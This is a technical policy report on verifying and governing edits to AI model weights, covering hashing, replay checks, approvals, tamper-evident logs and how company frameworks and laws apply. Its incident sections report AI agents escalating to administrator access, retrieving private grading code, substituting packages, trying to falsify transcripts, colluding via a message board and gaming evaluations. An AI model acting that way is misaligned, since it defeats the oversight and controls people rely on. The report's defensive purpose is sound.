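A Merkle tree shows which matrices in a checkpoint changed, whereas a single hash of the whole checkpoint shows only that something changed. To build the tree, a program hashes each matrix separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 1,024 matrices, changing one alters its own hash and the ten above it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models and datasets, offers separate hashes for each layer so that an auditor can confirm which layers stayed the same.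 Layer hashes suit fact edits, which usually change only a few layers.

Hashes don't show who produced a file, and an attacker who replaces a checkpoint may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature makes undetected replacement harder. The signer computes the signature from the hash and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed file.

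*BadEngram* (2026) describes a test of signed hashes on a full-size checkpoint. The checking program accepted the original and, after an attack changed six blocks of weights, flagged exactly those six. The paper also lists what such a program misses: files that were already malicious when signed, a compromised signing system, and changes in memory after the check. If an engineer slips in an extra change before the company signs the checkpoint, the signature will still be valid, so the company also needs to check the edit itself.

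### The replay check, step by step

1. Check the signatures on the parent checkpoint, the change record, the script and the numerical inputs.
2. On a machine that the editor does not control, load the parent and run the script on the inputs, using the software versions in the record.
3. Save the result in the same number format as the edited checkpoint.
4. Check that both checkpoints contain the same matrices, with the same names and dimensions and nothing extra.
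5. Check that every matrix the record does not list as edited is identical to the parent's.
6. For each edited matrix, subtract the recomputed weights from the submitted ones. The remainder should be zero everywhere.

For a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, step 5 covers more than 99% of the weights, and comparing hashes is enough to check them. The reviewer should apply the same rule to the other files a model needs, such as the table used to split text into tokens. A change to one of these files can alter the model's answers even if all the weights stay the same.

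The two-number example of a ROME edit shows what step 6 adds. The parent matrix is the identity, and the record gives the key (1, 0), the value (0, 1) and C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Suppose the reviewer receives one of these matrices:

| Submitted matrix | Output for the key | Rank of the difference from the parent | Remainder after the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: [[0, 1/2], [1, 1/2]] | (0, 1) | 1 | Zero |
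| Altered, A: [[0, 1/2], [1, 3/4]] | (0, 1) | 2 | [[0, 0], [0, 1/4]] |
| Altered, B: [[0, 1/4], [1, 3/4]] | (0, 1) | 1 | [[0, −1/4], [0, 1/4]] |

All three return the correct value for the key, so a test of the declared fact would pass them all. Checking the rank would expose A but not B. Subtracting the recomputed matrix exposes both, and the remainder shows which weights are wrong and by how much. For the input (0, 1), for example, B returns (1/4, 3/4) where the declared edit would return (1/2, 1/2).

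A remainder may come from a mistake in the record rather than from tampering. Matrix B, for example, is exactly what ROME produces when C is [[4, 1], [1, 4]], so the engineer may have recorded the wrong C. In either case, the company can reject the checkpoint and ask for a corrected record.

The reviewer can replay an edit without repeating the search that led to it, which took GPT-6 Astra hours for the Qwen repair. For ROME, the reviewer can start from the saved key and value. MEMIT runs the model again between layers, so either the record has to include each layer's keys and gaps or the reviewer has to run the model too. To replay a merge, the reviewer needs every checkpoint that went into it.

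### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so it rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

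Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers at once, and different GPU models group them differently. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's A100 adds the first eight products in a block of sixteen before the other eight, while the newer Hopper design adds all sixteen together. In another of their examples, the same short calculation gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S.

Quantization can have the same problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that rerunning a conversion on another platform can produce a different file, so a user cannot tell from a signature on the original weights which quantized file to accept. GGUF, a common format for quantized models, has no field for the software and hardware that produced the file. The paper compares quantization with Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. After a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in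 one Debian release are identical when rebuilt in a deliberately different environment.

A reviewer who accepts an edited checkpoint whenever every weight is within a small tolerance δ of the recomputed one can miss small changes that add up across many weights. In a matrix with n columns, if every input entry has size 1, these changes can shift an output by as much as nδ. GPT-2 XL's second feed-forward matrix has 6,400 columns, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would allow a shift of 0.64. The drift can also build up over a series of edits if each one starts from the last accepted file. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) rejects tolerances for this reason and requires every bit to match.

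Exact matches are easier to get for a weight edit than for training, because the record can include the results of the difficult calculations. For a rank-one edit with column a and row b, each new weight is

W′ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ

If the record contains a and b, recomputing each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so there is no long sum whose order could change the result. The script still has to specify whether the computer rounds after each operation or only once, after both. The reviewer can check separately that a and b follow from k, v and C. That comparison may need a tolerance, but it covers 8,000 numbers in GPT-2 XL instead of the matrix's 10 million weights.

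Other edits need long sums. Computing these sums in 64 bits and rounding to 16 at the end removes most mismatches between machines. Suppose two machines' 64-bit results differ by 10⁻¹³ for weights near 1, where neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. For each weight, the chance that a rounding boundary falls between the two results is about 1 in 10 billion. Over a matrix of 37.7 million weights, the chance of any mismatch is about 0.4%.

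A company can remove the remaining mismatches by running every edit and replay on the same type of processor with the same software. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further in *OPEN-1B* (2026), with a software library that gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. The library adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds after every operation, treats extremely small numbers as zero, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. This makes calculations several times slower, which matters little for an edit that takes seconds.

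A company can also avoid having to choose a tolerance by releasing the recomputed checkpoint and discarding the one the editor submitted. Undeclared changes in the submitted file then never reach users, even if they are smaller than the rounding errors. Comparing the two files is still useful for finding mistakes in the record, but the final tests have to run on the recomputed file.

### Replaying a training run costs far more

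Researchers first tried to verify training runs, which are much harder to repeat than edits. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights. A verifier therefore has no single correct result to check against unless the trainer also discloses the starting weights and every later random choice.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save checkpoints during training, so that a verifier can rerun selected segments and check that the resulting weights match within a tolerance. But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can fake this evidence with less computation than training requires. It also found no known way to set a tolerance that reliably distinguishes noise in honest training from cheating.

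Later work focused on exact replay. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate in higher precision and log which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different GPU could copy those rounding decisions and get identical weights. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then keep halving the section that contains the first mismatch until they find the disputed step.

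Xia and colleagues save cost by replaying a random sample of steps, which the auditor chooses only after the trainer has committed to the records. If N steps include k false ones and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 10 picks from 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one false step and 23% for five. To have a 95% chance of picking a single false step, the auditor would have to pick 190. The paper tries to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or updates. This made audits 49% and 67% faster for two kinds of altered learning rate, but 38% slower for skipped updates, which looked too ordinary.

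| What the verifier repeats | Comparison | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Selected stretches of training, in *Proof-of-Learning* | Within a tolerance | The trainer stores many full checkpoints |
| A disputed run, in Srivastava and colleagues | Exact across three types of GPU | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long; the largest model had 117 million weights |
| A random sample of steps, in Xia and colleagues | Exact on matching hardware and software | Training takes 13 to 50% longer for models with 7 billion weights |
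| Any step, in Donaghy and colleagues | Exact on several makes of processor | Training takes about 5 times as long |
| A whole weight edit | Exact if the record fixes the arithmetic | Usually seconds or minutes |

Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights for 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. Replaying the whole run on one machine would be hard, so they published the data, the code and a hash for every step, and rely on many volunteers to check one step each. An edit has so few steps that one reviewer can check them all.

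Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a replay, and some designs also keep the data secret, but they are still slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights, while their own method took 6 seconds on a similar task. A replay is simpler for edits inside a company, where a reviewer can see the weights.

### Signed records of how a file was made

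The replay needs signed files, and the industry has begun to agree on formats for them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Open Source Security Foundation. A separate signature file lists the hash of every file in a model, including its weights, settings and token table, and one signature covers the whole list. Companies can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, which links signatures to login identities and logs them.

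An OMS signature identifies the publisher and shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed. It does not have to include how the files were made, although the foundation plans to add details such as data sources and hardware. Two formats from ordinary software can record this information. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about files, which it identifies by their hashes. For an edited checkpoint, it can list the parent checkpoint, script and inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a provenance record in this format and sets levels of protection for it. Build level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key inaccessible to the code it runs.

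For weight edits, a company could have a service of this kind run the engineer's editing script and produce the official edited checkpoint. The engineer would submit the script and its inputs instead of finished weights, and could not forge the signed record from inside the script.

By 2026, some large companies had started to sign their released models. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalog with OMS. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which IBM's instructions use, is labeled "alpha". An Internet-Draft by Sharif would extend signing to training data, quantized weights and individual model outputs, but it is one person's proposal, not a standard. These signed releases are evidence that companies can sign very large files in practice, but not that any of them sign a record for each weight edit.

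### Checking the model that users reach

Servers may run different weights even when the file on disk is correct. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how someone could change the data after a file is checked but before it is used. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, which tempts companies to check rarely.

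Sentry narrows this gap by hashing weights on the GPU as they load, up to 269 times faster than the CPU program it was compared with. It doesn't protect the weights after loading, so any program with enough access can then change them in the GPU's memory while the file on disk still matches its signature.

A company can look for changes to loaded weights by hashing them in memory at intervals. The hashes may not match those of the weight file even if nobody has tampered with the weights, because serving software often splits matrices between GPUs or converts them to another format. The company therefore needs reference hashes from a trusted server with the same setup.

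An attacker who controls the server could also make it report the correct hashes. Hardware attestation defends against this by having the chip itself sign a measurement of what it has loaded, with a key that software cannot read. Spoczynski and Melara designed their system to use attestation that covers GPUs, but they list this as a future feature that depends on new Intel hardware.

Checks from outside the server are easier to run but weaker. A company can send fixed prompts to the live model and compare its token probabilities with those of the approved checkpoint. This would probably reveal a swapped model or a broad edit, but it could miss a backdoor if the prompts don't include its trigger. The company should also sign and check the serving code, because that code can remove a direction from the model's internal vectors without changing any weights.

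### A harmful edit can pass the replay

A perfect match shows that the edited checkpoint follows from the parent, the script and the inputs, but not that the edit is harmless. If the makers of PoisonGPT had recorded their key, value and C correctly, a replay would have reproduced the false claim about Yuri Gagarin exactly. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that an auditor can be certain which data trained their model, but that the data may still be biased.

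A reviewer therefore has to examine the inputs as well. Nobody can tell what a value vector does by looking at its 1,600 numbers, but the reviewer can put it into the parent model in place of the matrix's output and see which answer the model gives, or repeat the gradient search from the prompt and answer in the record. For directional ablation, the reviewer can recompute r from the listed prompts and read the prompts to see which behavior they bring out. The reviewer needs to read a script from an AI system line by line, especially if it contains long lists of unexplained numbers. For a merge, the inputs are whole models, so the reviewer has to rely on their provenance and on tests.

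An edit made from harmless inputs can still make a model worse, as the Qwen repair did with thinking turned off. A replay does not measure this, so someone other than the editor should test the checkpoint that passed the replay.

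## Who should approve a weight edit, and who may write to the weights?

Replay checks and tests protect users only if nobody can release an edited checkpoint without them. A company therefore has to decide who may write to its checkpoints and who approves changes, then enforce those decisions in its systems. Banks and software companies use four controls for similar problems: separation of duties, least privilege, two-person approval and tamper-evident logs.

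### Changing weights and stealing them

In security, confidentiality means keeping data secret, and integrity means keeping it free of unauthorized changes. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting the confidentiality of model weights, but there is no equivalent for protecting their integrity.

Some defenses against theft do little against tampering. Limits on outgoing network traffic make theft harder because a thief has to copy the weights out of the company, about a terabyte for a model of Marin's size. Someone who edits the file in place sends nothing out. Tampering also requires permission to write to the file, while theft requires only permission to read it.

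OpenAI's publications about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mostly treat access to weights as one problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) promises more isolated test environments and "further controlling access to model weights". According to the company's technical report, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model family behind most of the attack into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main model involved, which a company can do only if it knows which models those are.

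These steps also make tampering harder, because fewer accounts can reach the files. But they are a response to a dangerous model, and a company also needs rules for ordinary cases, when an engineer has a good reason to change a checkpoint.

### Four controls on one edit

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to repair a fault in a model, as the MIT researchers did with Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the company wants to release the repaired model. Under separation of duties, no single person or system carries out every step. Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions its job requires. Applying both principles could produce the following arrangement.

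| Role | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, human or AI | The parent checkpoint | Files in a sandbox |
| Build service | The parent, the editor's script and its inputs | New checkpoints in the release store, without overwriting old ones |
| Evaluator | The rebuilt checkpoint | Test results |
| Approvers | Everything above | Approvals |
| Serving computers | Approved checkpoints | Nothing |
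| Storage administrators | File names and permissions | Permissions, if a second administrator agrees |

The editor can change a sandbox copy as often as necessary. When an edit is worth keeping, the build service recomputes it from the editor's script, and the evaluator tests the rebuilt file. The approvers then read the change record and the test results and approve one specific hash. The serving computers load only files whose hashes have been approved, so a change made after approval cannot reach users unnoticed.

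With two-person approval, one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to release an edit. It also catches mistakes, provided the approvers work independently. If each misses 20% of bad edits, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second approver trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. The approvers should therefore record their decisions before seeing each other's, and at least one should come from outside the editor's team.

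The rule has to apply to executives as well. An executive who can change the approval settings alone can also release an edit alone, so changing the settings should take two people.

A tamper-evident log records every write, approval and change of permissions in a way that exposes later alterations. Each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. In a log of 1,000 entries, altering entry 500 changes its own hash and the 500 after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of these hashes, or delete the most recent entries. To make such tampering detectable, the company can send the newest hash every hour to a system that the log's administrators do not control. Someone could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without causing a mismatch. The storage system has to write the entries itself, because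 a person hiding a weight edit would leave it out of the log.

### The measures in the IAPS report

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several of these controls for whole models. More than one person should authorize a model before it goes into use, and someone should independently check that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. The company should log who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model was supposed to behave. It should also keep comparing the models it serves with reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

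They also want companies to keep a snapshot of every training step, which could include the weights, gradients, optimizer state, settings, random seeds and data. They concede that this would probably require too much storage. In Marin's run, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up almost 8 tebibytes, so saving them at each of about 390,000 steps would take about 3 million tebibytes. A weight edit has only one step, and the parent and edited checkpoints of a model that size take up about 2 terabytes together. If the edit is repeatable, the company can keep just the parent and the script.

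Their proposals for training data would also suit checkpoints. One is storage that accepts each file once and then blocks changes to it. Another is canary testing, in which a company plants known bad samples to see whether its data filters catch them. A security team could test the approval process for weight edits the same way, by submitting an edit that includes an undeclared change, using a checkpoint that cannot reach users.

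Keeping attackers from replacing a model also gives defenders more options for detecting poisoned data. Companies do this first in the most favorable plan in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*.

### Three failures of control

The following incidents are evidence of how people and AI agents get around reviews and permissions, which a company would also rely on for weight edits. None of the incidents was a closed-form edit.

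On May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with a user's message. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for a problem that February.

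xAI had a review process, but someone still released an unreviewed change to users. This is a good reason to have the serving computers check for approval themselves. Publishing weight changes would help less than publishing prompts, because anyone can read a prompt and object to it, but few people could tell what a weight change does from the published difference.

In the second case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alleges that a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian tampered with the code of an internal model training project in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) from Tian. Fortune (2024) reports social media claims of up to $10 million in damage, but ByteDance says the interference did not affect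 its official projects. If the allegation is true, an intern was able to disrupt a research project in two successive months. The case is weaker evidence about releases, since the company denies that any harm went beyond research.

On July 19, 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator access to a research cluster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's later account that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The account does not show that any agent edited a model's weights. But people who approve a weight edit rely on test results, so they need to know that the editor could not alter the tests.

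OpenAI's technical report describes several weaknesses that would matter just as much in a store of checkpoints:

- Many research workloads shared one login for the package store, and agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. Separate logins would make it easier to limit each agent and to trace what it did.
- On July 19, agents found signing-key material in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrators again. A signed approval is worthless if an editor can reach the signing key.
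- An agent had earlier made the store keep the agent's own software under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. Approving a hash instead of a file name protects against this kind of substitution.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Weight edits need a similar rule, so that an engineer who sees a released model misbehave knows who can withdraw it.

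### When the editor is an AI agent

AI agents already do much of the work at AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Companies are likely to use agents both to edit weights and to review edits.

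Approval for a weight edit should come from a named person, through a system that no agent can write to. The build service should look up the approval there and not accept an agent's word that it has one. The July incident shows why it matters who gives approval. One agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems when it recognized that it should not, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the agents' message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

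An agent that edits weights should not also judge the edit, because it would probably rely on the same assumptions for both. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tests, GPT-6 Astra's failed repairs rested on assumptions it had never checked. An agent may also prioritize passing the review over the quality of the edit. Greenblatt and two METR staff members concluded that the July agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software scoring their work operated.

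An agent's own assessment can still be informative, as when Astra doubted its small gain on Gemma. A reviewer should read such statements but rely on tests that someone other than the agent ran.

A second AI system could do much of the reviewing. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the July agents' dangerous actions when the company later ran it on some of their sessions. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that attackers can compromise safety monitors too, and that defenders may need monitoring from an independent source. Another copy of the editing model would be a poor reviewer because it would tend to share the editor's blind spots. Separate sessions do not guarantee independence either. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government agencies buy AI systems from several developers and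 use them to check one another's work. An AI company could check its edits the same way.

Asking an agent for an edit can create risk when no edit can work. The July evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and the agents kept looking for other ways to succeed. Since AI editors are bad at recognizing when no edit can work, an engineer should tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable. The agent should also run with the same safeguards as the versions customers use. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

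From a transcript, the reviewer can see which commands the agent ran, what data it used, how many attempts it discarded and whether it tried to reach files outside its task. The agent's written reasoning can reveal more. Some of the July agents, for example, wrote that their actions were arguably unauthorized and went ahead anyway. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever Astra-class models use tools, a requirement that would cover a session like the one that repaired Qwen.

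Some of the July agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, so software that the agent cannot alter has to record the session. The reviewer should also compare the file changes in the transcript with the storage system's log. Even a complete and accurate transcript cannot rule out side effects of the edit that the agent didn't notice.

### How much review is worth the delay?

Banerjee and Aarne warn that companies resist many of their measures because they slow down work. Banerjee writes in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that the security methods need little new research and that the main obstacle is implementing them.

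The time spent on review depends mostly on which edits need approval. A team might try 200 edits a week and release two of them. If two people each spent an hour reviewing every trial, the reviews would take 400 hours a week, or about ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the two releases would take four hours.

The benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often a harmful edit would get through. OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much a serious problem can set a company back when it is discovered late. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A bad weight edit might be a much smaller setback, since the company could often go back to the parent model, unless the edited model had already harmed users or helped to train other models.

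A company can keep most of the speed by requiring more approval as the possible consequences grow. The following tiers are a proposal.

| What will happen to the edited checkpoint | Approval | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in a sandbox | None | Automatic log; no route to shared storage |
| A few colleagues will try it, without access to important systems | One person other than the editor | Full change record and short tests |
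| It will train or grade other models, or act as an agent inside the company | Two people, one from another team | Replay check and full tests |
| Customers will use it, or the company will publish it | Two people, one from another team | The same, followed by a gradual release |
| It will monitor other AI systems or review weight edits | Two people, one from the security team | The same, with a different AI system assisting the review |
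| The company is going back to an approved checkpoint in an emergency | One person on call | Review by a second person the next day |

As with change records, the size of the weight difference does not affect the tier. A routine quantization of a released model belongs in the same tier as any other release, though its review can be short.

A gradual release helps because tests can miss unwanted behavior. OpenAI describes a model that, during limited and monitored internal use, showed unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed. Staff paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Approvers could likewise release an edit to a small group first and keep the parent model ready to replace it.

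Small companies will not have enough people to give each role to a different person. One person can run both the build service and the tests, as long as whoever makes an edit does not also approve it. If large companies give write access to only a few specialists, those specialists gain a lot of power and become obvious targets for recruitment or login theft. With a build service, even the specialists do not need to write to the release store directly.

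### What outside assessors could check

Employees who review edits still work for the company that wants to release those edits. Since late 2026, outside assessors have also worked inside two leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to its employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

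OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He spoke of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of the promise.

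Two of the pilots are closely related to the oversight of weight edits. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. An agent that secretly edited its successor's weights would be doing this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Whoever approves weight edits could rely on the same kinds of tests.

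Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For weight edits, a company could make claims like these:

| Claim | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| Every model in use has two approvals from people who did not edit it | Collect hashes from the serving computers and compare them with the approvals |
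| No account can both edit a checkpoint and approve it | Read the list of permissions and try both actions with a test account |
| Every edited checkpoint outside a sandbox has a change record | Match each write in the storage log to a record |
| Approvers examine the evidence | Read a random sample of reviews and interview the approvers |

Software can check the first three claims for every edit. The last needs human judgment, but people can check it on a fairly small sample. If approvers had passed 5% of edits without properly reviewing them, a random sample of 59 reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those edits.

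Assessors would need access to the weights and a record of how they were changed, as well as the ability to query the finished model. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who had its weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not. For a weight edit, the corresponding evidence is the parent model, the edited checkpoint and the change record. Assessors should also see edits well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint miss risks from internal use, such as a model trying to poison its successor.

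It also matters who chooses the evidence that assessors see. OpenAI set the dates that Greenblatt and the METR staff could investigate, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their scope. OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. An assessor who receives only a selection of change records cannot discover an edit that has no record. To find one, the assessor would need the complete storage log. Assessors could also receive the log's newest hash every hour. This would give them evidence if anyone at the company later rewrote the log, without revealing anything about the weights.

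## Do company safety frameworks and laws cover weight edits?

Approvals, logs and replay checks are optional unless a company's published policy or a law requires them. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they will apply. The research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks have been a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

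One case is enough to compare the company frameworks and laws. A developer sells access to a frontier model and keeps the weights private. An engineer corrects one fact with a rank-one edit, which takes ten minutes on one chip, and the edited checkpoint replaces the original for all customers the same day. If the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the edit takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. In a harmful variant, the edit also makes the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, and nobody has noticed.

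A rule's duties apply once a certain event, called its trigger, occurs. Triggers in current rules are based on the amount of computing used, what the model can do, or its deployment, when people start to use it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Anthropic promises a Risk Report on its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it will analyze a single model in two situations:

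- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all such models.

An edit that corrects a fact meets neither condition. The harmful variant doesn't meet the first, because a model that refuses less is not more capable. Even a large gain in capability might not count, since Anthropic compares the model with the strongest ones it has analyzed. A gain like the one GPT-6 Astra gave Qwen could still leave an old, weak Claude model far below them. The condition for internal models suits weight edits better because it concerns risk. An edit that planted a dangerous goal would meet it, but only after someone at Anthropic had found the goal.

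The next regular Risk Report would cover the edited model unless Anthropic had withdrawn it by then. Each report describes the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so an edit released the day after that date could wait about seven months for the next report. Anthropic does not promise to list individual edits. It does promise to keep its safeguards as the latest report describes them, or to "track and report noteworthy changes". If that report counted refusals as a safeguard, the promise would apply to an edit that weakened them, provided somebody measured the change.

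From October 2024, Anthropic's policy was to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The test edit would add almost no operations, but the six-month rule would eventually have led to a reassessment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the computing trigger now appears only in the list of past changes.

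Anthropic's security recommendations for the whole industry say that once AI can automate AI research, developers have to account for "unauthorized modification of models" and should have controls that bind even the CEO. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. Its own plan for the same stage includes keeping logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and having AI search them for suspicious behavior. If Anthropic counted edits to release checkpoints as critical, this plan would commit it to logging them.

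Anthropic has otherwise concentrated on theft. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from 2024 to make theft harder by requiring several people to authorize access to weights. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop, arguing partly that the few employees who could steal a model did not change the level of risk much. That argument does not apply to tampering, because a single employee with write access can alter the model that every customer uses.

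### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers updated deployments as well as new ones, but only if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report deals with the risks at that level. The High and Critical thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The edited model is an updated deployment, but correcting a fact has no plausible chance of moving it across any of these thresholds.

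OpenAI's examples of covered changes include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that models it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The footnote does not mention closed-form edits, but staff would probably treat them the same way. However, a company discovers unexpected increases by testing, and nobody could have guessed the effect of the Qwen repair from the number of weights it changed.

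The footnote no longer fits OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. An edit to Astra could still go without a new evaluation if the existing safeguards report already addressed the risks at that level. This is reasonable for a corrected fact but much less so for the harmful variant, because the model's refusals are one of the safeguards such a report can rely on. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working, but this again depends on someone noticing the failure.

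OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI could therefore bring weight edits under the framework without changing its text. It may also change the text. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, so version 2 may since have been replaced.

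Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among nine company policies that do. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The third version, from September 2025, instead calls for regular evaluations of the most powerful models, so the test edit could wait for the next one. The framework's security levels mainly address theft of the weights.

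### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

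The small amount of compute used in the test case does not exempt the developer, because the original training run already put the model over the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run is part of that model's lifecycle, so the edited checkpoint is legally the same model and the same duties apply.

Documentation is the firmest of these duties. Article 53 requires the provider to "draw up and keep up-to-date" a technical file that includes the training and testing process and evaluation results. If an edit makes the file wrong, the provider must correct it. But the Act doesn't list weight edits among the file's required contents, and a provider could comply with far less detail than a change record contains. The provider normally shows the file to the authorities only on request.

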